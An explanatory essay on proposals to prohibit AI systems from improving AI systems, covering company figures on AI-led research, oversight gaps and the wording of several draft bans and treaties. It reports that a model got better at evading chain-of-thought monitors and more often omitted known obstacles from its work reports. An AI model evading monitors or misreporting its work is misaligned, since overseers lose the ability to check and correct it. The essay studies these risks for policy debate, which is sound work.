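# The case for prohibiting AI systems from improving AI systems

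## What it means for AI to improve AI, and how far it has gone

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. For example, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, might want to know whether a change in training makes a small model better at arithmetic. She gives the question to an agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks with little help. The agent writes the training code, runs the experiment, reads the scores and proposes the next experiment. She reviews the result and decides whether to continue. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

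In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In its extreme form, fully autonomous self-improvement, no human directs or carries out any necessary step. Some scientists, campaign groups and lawmakers want to prohibit this extreme form, or something broader, before anyone achieves it.

In this debate, a successor is a new AI system of similar or greater ability that an existing system helps to create. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Much of this work can be automated while people still make the decisions. The term "self-improvement" is imprecise, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" refers to. Usually, one model helps people train a different model that replaces it, rather than rewriting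 itself.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea in 1965, long before the companies existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

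Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. By his definition, the machine would design machines better than people do, but it might still be unable to design one better than itself. Even an unbroken series of improvements might not be an explosion, if each one is smaller or takes longer than the last. But the process may not need a machine that beats people at everything, which is where Good started. A system that is very good at AI research and mediocre at much else might be enough.

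In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the modern version. AI speeds up AI research, which makes it possible to run more AI systems, and faster and more capable ones, which speed up the research again. They think growth could in principle be faster than exponential. They also expect frictions to eventually slow it into an S-curve, but say nobody knows at what point. Researchers use growth models to study whether the gains compound. This determines the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from months to decades.

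### Four degrees of automation

AI can contribute to AI development to different degrees, from a chatbot that answers a programmer's question to a system that builds its own successor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. Four degrees matter for the argument about a ban.

In the mildest case, AI assists a researcher who plans the study and writes most of the code, for example by suggesting a fix when the program crashes.

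AI systems can also complete whole tasks that a person assigns. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis to reproduce the paper's results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The task takes skill, but a person has chosen the paper and knows what the answer should look like.

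When AI leads, the person supplies an aim and supervises, and the system does most of the work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small-scale example. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, used an AI product as an ordinary customer would and asked it, in a single prompt, to train from scratch as large a language model as its environment allowed. It did so without further help. When asked to improve the model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, some of which apparently worked. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so it was not a successor, but Conitzer's point was that AI can now carry out many of the necessary steps without human help.

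At the top of the scale, AI builds its successor alone. It identifies a problem, decides what work is needed, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. No public example exists, though the closest is perhaps an experiment in a preprint from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities, which The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes. The researchers gave a mid-sized open model graded practice problems in mathematics and access to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to itself and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the self-improvement was not recursive, since no gain built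 on an earlier one. Nobody seems to have replicated the result yet, and the researchers want a person to approve every model that another model makes.

The degrees have no sharp boundaries between them. In October 2026 Conitzer was in a working group asked to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, and its members soon found that they meant different things by the term. Does the term apply if people still do some steps but AI makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer thinks is already happening? Does it apply if people only supply more hardware, or only approve the AI's proposals? Anyone drafting a ban has to settle these questions in its wording.

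### Where things stood in November 2026

Anthropic has published the most about itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools. By Anthropic's own count, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. These numbers measure code output more than research progress. The Next Web also notes that human review has become the bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time, a machine that writes it instantly only doubles the pace, because the other half takes as long as before.

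The index that Anthropic introduced in September is a more telling measure. It uses Epoch's scale and draws on internal records such as Slack messages to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development happens at each level. The share that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In over 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated, meaning that it did large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Leading a quarter of the work is also far from building a successor, a distinction made in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, which also reports the company's warning about the risk of letting AI systems rate work that AI systems did.

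OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that people still set the priorities. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it claims "strong progress", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On November 17 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's own risk framework.

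The companies reported these figures themselves and have products to sell, and both deny full autonomy. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

One outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, it spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, reports that scores on Anthropic's composite index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively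 estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the card's estimate at a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card's finding is closer to METR's estimate of 1.9 than it looks, because METR's figure covers acceleration from every cause. Crediting AI with 80% of the 0.9 increase gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. That is short of a doubling, though the top of METR's interval would give 2.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a later card, for the model Haiku 5.5, had already reported a total speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models in its data.

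The number is fragile, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. METR also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Salvaggio notes that all this came out in the month when the company planned to list its shares, which is a reason for suspicion. But METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's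 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Staff gave far higher numbers in informal Slack polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster coding doesn't translate into a faster company. Overall, the material is fairly good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading developer, but poor evidence of how much.

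Anthropic employees told METR that AI contributes to research there mainly as an assistant. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR saw some signs, however, that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and had little confidence in that conclusion.

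### Why a closed loop is feared

A system can become more capable and keep its flaws. Suppose a model has picked up a goal that its developers never intended, or a habit of cutting corners. If that model writes its successor's training data and designs and grades its tests, the successor may inherit the flaw and the tests may miss it. If, for illustration, each generation had a 95% chance of preserving the intended goals, the chance that they were still intact after ten generations would be about 60% (0.95^10). People could repair the damage if they examined each generation before the next one started, but in a fully closed loop they don't. One of the main arguments against a ban is that AI systems might make such repairs themselves if they were good enough at alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

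The other worry is that oversight falls behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do at a given time and C_control is the ability of people and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. The paper notes that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats whether safety work and oversight are keeping pace as an open empirical question and proposes metrics that would help answer it.

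Anthropic's figures show that software already does nearly all of the monitoring of its AI agents. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week.

In system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). OpenAI also reports that the model is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Such omissions matter a good deal in a research agent, because each experiment builds on the report of the last one.

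Requiring human approval may not help much. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple programs in a setting they know well. Someone approving a superhuman system's plan for an even more capable one would find it harder still to refuse.

### What the dispute is about

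The case for a ban depends on most of the following claims. A closed loop of AI improving AI could go past the point where people can stop or reverse it. The acceleration may not become visible in time, so the limit has to be set first. CSET's researchers also think an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, though they don't base a ban on this. A limit set in advance is more likely to hold than case-by-case judgements by people who stand to gain from continuing. Developers who won't hold back alone might do so under a ban that also binds their rivals. Inspectors could catch enough of the violations. The danger outweighs the benefits everyone would give up, including help with safety research itself. Supporters of a ban also say the public agrees with them.

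Supporters of a ban would forbid AI systems from developing more capable successors without approval. Supporters of a graduated limit would allow AI to automate AI research up to a point, or after a waiting period, a test or a licence. Others want no special limit because they think the danger is too speculative or the benefits are too large to give up.

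## The wording of the proposed bans

None of the main proposals to stop AI systems from improving AI systems has become law. They include a statement by scientists, a campaign group's plan, a draft treaty, an appeal from a prominent researcher and several American bills. The narrowest would allow everything AI companies say they do today, while the broadest would end most research on general AI, whether done by people or machines.

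The proposed bans differ just as much in their approval clauses, which set out who may permit an otherwise forbidden act and on what conditions. A ban may require little more than paperwork if a company's own engineer can give permission, but it is close to absolute if only a new act of Congress can.

### Approval and assistance

In March 2024, scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The group agreed on a list of red lines, limits set in advance that no developer may cross. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rules out any AI system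 that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

The natural reading is that approval and assistance are separate conditions and both must hold, as when a club admits nobody without a ticket and identification. Suppose an agent proposes a better training method, and a researcher approves it but leaves the agent to train the new model. The agent had approval but hardly any assistance, so it violated the ban. Training would also violate the ban if engineers helped with it all week but nobody explicitly approved it.

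The assistance condition is the more unusual of the two. Conitzer worried that a person who only gives approval would end up deferring to the system. Someone who must do part of the work is more likely to notice that something is wrong. But the statement sets no minimum amount of assistance. Supplying the computers or fixing a single bug might count, and members of Conitzer's working group disagreed about these cases.

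The red line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without these words, a developer could argue that its model had not changed its own weights but had trained a different model, which is how companies usually work. The word "similar" matters because a system could multiply by creating equally capable systems, without becoming more capable itself. The red line does not cover weaker models. The AI product that trained a language model for Conitzer did so with his approval and almost no help, but the result was too weak to count as a violation.

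Taken literally, the line concerns what a system "should be able to" do, even if it never does it. A developer could comply by keeping its models too weak to build a successor, or by denying a strong model access to the weights, training code and computers it would need. The second way is much cheaper, but it works only while the model can't get around the barriers.

The statement requires "human" approval without specifying which human, so an employee of the developer could give it. The scientists wanted governments involved in other ways. Developers would have to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and show convincingly, for example through experiments or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the red lines. Countries whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Another red line rules out systems that can consistently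 mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. The approval clause depends on this, because approval provides little protection if the system has misled the person giving it.

The statement is not legally binding. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials the day after they agreed on it, and the organisers said the officials were enthusiastic.

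### Bans without an approver

ControlAI, a campaign group, went further in October 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for at least 20 years. One of the plan's conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". As worded, this applies whether or not the AI acts autonomously, and an engineer who approved every step would still be in breach.

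Engineers have used programs to improve other programs for decades, so the condition needs a definition of AI that excludes ordinary software. The plan uses the term "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A language model is a found system because a training process sets its weights. A conventional compiler, which translates code into machine instructions and often makes it faster, is not a found system because people wrote it. Because the definition depends on how developers made a system and requires no test of its abilities, it is easier to apply than any definition of superintelligence.

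The condition doesn't specify what counts as improving an AI system. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and some of that code presumably helps to train the next Claude. If writing such code counts, the condition forbids what the leading developers do every day.

Under the plan, countries would first pass laws and create institutions to enforce such conditions at home. International institutions would then keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Finally, researchers would work out the science needed for powerful AI that people can control. The 20 years are ControlAI's estimate of how long the first measures could hold if governments carried them out correctly, not an expiry date.

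Bengio's proposal is much narrower. In September 2026 he called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to the Pakistani outlet BOL News, he argued that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if doing so could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. If OpenAI and Anthropic are right that they haven't reached full autonomy, the ban would not restrict their current work.

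A ban on only full autonomy would let a developer stay legal indefinitely by leaving one trivial step to a person. The word "meaningful" is presumably there to prevent this, but someone then has to judge whether the oversight is meaningful. Because of the "if", someone also has to judge where the process might lead. ControlAI's condition requires neither judgement, but it covers far more.

### Forbidding the research

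In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, drafted a treaty that would restrict AI self-improvement indirectly. Its first article commits each country not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it. Research into better ways to train general AI would be forbidden whether it was done by people or by an AI system, even one that people supervised closely.

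The draft limits training runs by the number of elementary calculations, or operations, they use. It bans runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 require approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft caps further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 operations.

The draft also limits hardware. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its theoretical speed, a cluster at that limit would take about two weeks to carry out 10^22 operations and about four years for 10^24.

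A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 operations what took nine times as many two years earlier. Some advances exceed that rate. According to one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They also worry that entirely different approaches might need far less computing power. For these reasons they would restrict research as well as training, although they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

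The draft would require countries to stop research that contributes to frontier AI development or makes violations harder to detect. People could still use existing AI and build narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. The draft may leave a gap for self-improvement, though, because its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as writing better prompts. An agent that improved its own instructions without changing its weights would fall outside that definition.

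A technical body would approve medium-sized training runs, and the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, could each veto its decisions. If a developer broke the training limits without authorisation, the parties would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Intent is hard to prove, and without this presumption a company could claim that it was only trying to build a better chatbot.

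The treaty has no fixed term and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously would also have to be in place. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other countries might eventually disrupt their AI projects by other means.

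Scher and colleagues cite an international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a legal precedent. That protocol only bans using such weapons and transferring them to others, whereas their draft has to prevent superintelligence from existing even once, including by accident. Nobody knows the point after which people could no longer stop or reverse the process. They therefore start the prohibition well before superintelligence, at the activities that lead towards it.

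The draft treaty's controls fall mainly on training. Scher and colleagues concede that once an AI system can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people run AI systems, which is more invasive. In 2025 they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately. No country has, and by the following August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. That may fall short of what Scher and colleagues meant by substantial automation, but the treaty would have to cover more now than when they drafted it.

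### A ban until an agency approves

In late September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced that he would introduce a Human Control Over AI Act, the American proposal that deals most directly with self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the summary he gave to the broadcaster CNBC. Under the bill, no model could recursively improve itself or, acting alone, alter its main goals or the mechanisms that contain it and shut it down. This ban would hold until the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency gave its approval. No report of the bill's introduction seems to have appeared since then, so its terms may still change.

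Small changes in wording would affect what the bans cover. Common Dreams, which also relies on CNBC, describes the target as AI that is capable of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input. A ban on the capability, rather than the act, would reach systems that never improve themselves. "Without human input" would exempt any process with a person somewhere in it, which is the weakness of banning only full autonomy. If the bill forbade only the combination of improving itself "and" modifying its objectives, a model could keep improving itself as long as it didn't change its objectives. Stan's account uses "or", which would forbid either one.

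Under Khanna's proposal, approval would come from a new federal agency that licenses both the training and the deployment of models. Independent auditors inside every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general models) would report to the agency. This approval clause is much stronger than the Beishing statement's, since developers couldn't approve their own work. It's less clear whether the agency would approve each project separately, which would make the ban work like a licence, or approve self-improvement in general once the safeguards were ready, which would make the ban temporary.

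The reported criminal penalties don't cover everything the ban prohibits. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A researcher who let a model train its successor, but left every safeguard on and deployed nothing, would break the ban without committing either offence. The bill may include another penalty for that case.

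Other American politicians have proposed both stronger and weaker measures. In a campaign document with no legal force, Abdul El-Sayed, then a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, promised a ban on recursive self-improvement and a cabinet-level agency that could order shutdowns, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal government track AI self-improvement. It would let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, see these capabilities as they develop, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Act would not ban self-improvement, but any agency that had to decide whether to approve it would need this kind of information.

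### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The proposal furthest along in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both went to committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce this one when the next Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

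The act would permanently ban superintelligence. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed the definition of superintelligence shortly before they introduced the act. Their one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. A prosecutor could plausibly have argued that some existing models met the first definition, but the second is harder to meet. In both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it is capable enough to disempower humanity.

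On its own, the permanent ban would do little to prevent self-improvement. A company could legally let each model build a better one until one turned out to be superintelligent. If supporters of a ban are right about the danger, it could already be too late to turn back by then.

To address this, the act also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to modify its own functions, deceive humans, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the September release, he described the target as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

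These descriptions don't cover the same systems. A model that edits its own weights modifies its own functions, but a model that trains a separate, better model does not, and AI companies build successors the second way. Casar's phrase covers the successors, but "instead of humans" suggests a system that replaces researchers, and today's agents mostly work alongside them. A court would apply the definition in the act rather than what Casar told reporters.

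The ban on precursors could also be very broad, because it concerns capacities. The mid-sized open model that edited its own weights in the University of Illinois experiment clearly had some capacity to modify its own functions, and many other models might have it too if given the same access. The Standard adds that the act would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. If "could help" is read broadly, that might include any good programming assistant.

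The pause on advanced AI would have the most immediate effect. It generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy those they hadn't yet released. The pause would stop these systems from improving themselves because it would stop anyone from improving them.

The 10^25 threshold is ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would forbid new training runs of that size, but the American pause would not cover them. The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, what takes 10^25 operations now will take about 10^24 in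 a little over two years, so the rule would weaken if the secretary left the threshold unchanged.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Politicians who want the pause to end quickly would therefore have to build up a regulator that many of them oppose, while supporters of the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

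After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval, but accounts differ on when. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop such models at all. The difference matters greatly for self-improvement because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If approval came only before public release, a model could help build its successor before any official had reviewed it.

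Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the prison term applies to certain decision-makers in companies and to people who act outside any company. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and could forfeit assets and intellectual property.

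"Recklessly" is also a lower standard than the "knowingly" in Khanna's provision on deployment. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An executive who went ahead with a training run after her staff warned that it might produce superintelligence could be guilty even if she expected it not to.

### The terms side by side

The table lists the Sanders-Casar act's lasting bans and its pause separately because they work differently. "Flat" means the ban has no approval clause. "Indirect" means the ban limits self-improvement by limiting something else.

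| Proposal | Kind | Act forbidden | Who may approve | Duration | Exemptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, 2024 (not binding) | Pending approval | AI copying or improving itself, or creating systems of similar or greater ability | Any human, and people must also assist | No end date | Creating weaker systems | None for developers; countries with inadequate rules lose market access |
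| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 (campaign plan) | Flat | AIs improving AIs | Nobody | Aims to hold for at least 20 years | Software that people wrote | A matter for national law |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 (no country has adopted it) | Indirect | Training above 10^24 operations; research that advances toward superintelligence | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes, for training between 10^22 and 10^24 | Until the dangers are under control, possibly decades | Use of existing AI; safe, narrow applications | Sanctions; disruption of projects |
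| Bengio's call, 2026 (public appeal) | Flat | AI independently developing more capable successors beyond meaningful oversight | None reported | None reported | Work under meaningful human oversight | None reported |
| Khanna's bill, 2026 (announced) | Pending approval | Recursive self-improvement; models changing their own objectives or controls | A federal agency | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves | None reported | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying unauthorised systems |
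| Sanders-Casar act, 2026: lasting bans (in committee) | Flat on superintelligence; on self-improvement, a ban on a capacity | Superintelligence; systems with precursor characteristics | Nobody, for superintelligence | Permanent, for superintelligence | None reported | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation to operate; forfeiture |
| Sanders-Casar act, 2026: pause (in committee) | Indirect | Training or modifying systems of 10^25 operations or more | Nobody during the pause; the new department afterwards | Until the department has its staff and rules | Systems below the threshold | As above |

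### Who can give permission

The Beijing statement lets developers approve their own work. The main danger in this is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants. The person who approves may own shares in the company and may have spent a year on the project. The requirement that people assist doesn't reduce this danger and probably increases it, because people who have worked on a successor will want to see it finished.

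A federal agency has no financial stake in the outcome, but it answers to a president. Executive Order 14409, issued under Trump, rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. If an agency's leaders also opposed mandatory licensing, they could approve every application, and a ban pending approval would then restrain nobody. Similarly, a secretary who disliked the restrictions in the Sanders-Casar act could raise its annual threshold.

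The draft treaty makes permission harder to get. Either superpower could veto a decision of the technical body, and both would have to agree to any change the council itself proposes. If they deadlock, the restrictions stay in force. This is a sensible default if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues think. But either country could also use its veto to block a rival's harmless project, and these two countries are the most likely to suspect each other.

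A flat ban avoids the question of whom to trust, but only until someone wants to change the law. A later Congress could repeal even the "permanent" ban in the Sanders-Casar act. ControlAI's plan calls for a freeze lasting decades while researchers work out how to keep powerful AI under control.

The proposed bans are often vaguer about the conditions for permission than about who would grant it. A statement that tens of thousands of people began signing in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". These conditions leave open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as strong. Khanna's summary refers to federal safeguards that don't exist yet, so its condition has no content until his agency writes the rules. Scher and colleagues used the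 statement as the starting point for their treaty, but the treaty's conditions are more specific, since outsiders could at least examine a record of years of successful alignment research.

None of the reported exemptions covers AI systems that help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues considered whether AI might do enough of this research to make a short pause sufficient, but concluded that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems might not be able to solve the problems quickly, and might themselves be misaligned or impossible to control. If one model finds and removes a dangerous behavior in another, it has arguably improved that model, so ControlAI's condition would forbid the repair unless "improving" means only making a system more capable.

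## Fixed rules against case-by-case judgement

If a company wants to use a capable model to help train a successor, a legislature could forbid it to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, or forbid it to rely on AI to an unreasonably dangerous degree. The first is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts. The second is a standard, because a court or an agency decides later what was unreasonable in the company's case.

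Most supporters of a ban want something close to a fixed rule. Long before anyone thought of regulating AI research, legal scholars worked out when such a rule makes more sense than case-by-case judgement, mostly using examples involving motorists and police officers.

### What each kind of law costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of cost. Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to find out in advance which conduct is harmful. Standards cost more to use, because anyone who wants to comply has to predict how an official will judge the case, often with a lawyer's help, and the official has to do the investigating that the lawmakers skipped. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

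The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the regulated act occurs. Lawmakers write a rule once, and it saves everyone a little each time it applies. If the rule costs W more to write than the standard and saves S per decision, it is cheaper overall after more than W/S decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detailed rule on AI-assisted training costs $5 million more to write than a one-line standard and saves $50,000 in lawyers' and officials' time per decision. The rule recovers its extra cost after 100 decisions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, counts roughly five frontier developers to regulate. If each one starts four large training runs a year, a rule about large runs takes five years to recover its cost. If methods change so fast that lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every two years, it never does.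 A rule about ordinary experiments would reach 100 decisions within hours, given that Anthropic alone has about 30,000 agents at work at any one time.

On administrative cost alone, fixed rules suit the small, frequent steps of AI research, and case-by-case judgement suits the few large ones. Supporters of a ban worry most about the large steps, so they need an argument about mistakes as well as one about cost.

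Kaplow also separated when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content is. Tax codes, for example, are rules that run to thousands of pages. A fixed limit on AI improving AI could likewise distinguish between large and small models or between kinds of task. Many complaints that rules are crude are really about short rules, although a long rule takes more effort to learn and gives lawyers more chances to find loopholes.

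### Why anyone would accept a crude rule

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made the argument about mistakes. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he presented rules as a way of allocating power among decision-makers. He started from the premise that rules are generalisations, and generalisations have exceptions.

Schauer (1991) summarises the theory in *Rules and the Rule of Law* using the example of a restaurant with a sign that reads "No dogs allowed". The purpose is presumably to spare the customers a nuisance. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it does not keep out a bear. Numerical rules have the same defect. In *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, Schauer (2005) explained that a limit of 120 kilometres per hour on the motorway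 between Rome and Naples reflects average drivers in average cars on average roads. An excellent driver on an empty road may break the limit safely, while a poor driver in fog may obey it and kill someone.

On Schauer's account, the sign is a rule because the staff follow it even when it gives the wrong answer. If the waiter could admit any dog that seemed quiet, the sign would only be advice. Schauer also answered the objection that it is foolish to follow a rule one knows to be wrong in the case at hand. He replied that people who may depart from a rule whenever it seems wrong will sometimes be mistaken about that too. He asked whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that produces ten. He also thought it reasonable for someone to limit her own discretion in advance if she feared underestimating how often she errs.

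The head of research at the company in the example has to decide whether the model's plan for a successor is safe, while a rival may be weeks behind and her own staff want to go ahead. She may judge well most of the time, but her judgement is probably not at its best when she most wants to make an exception.

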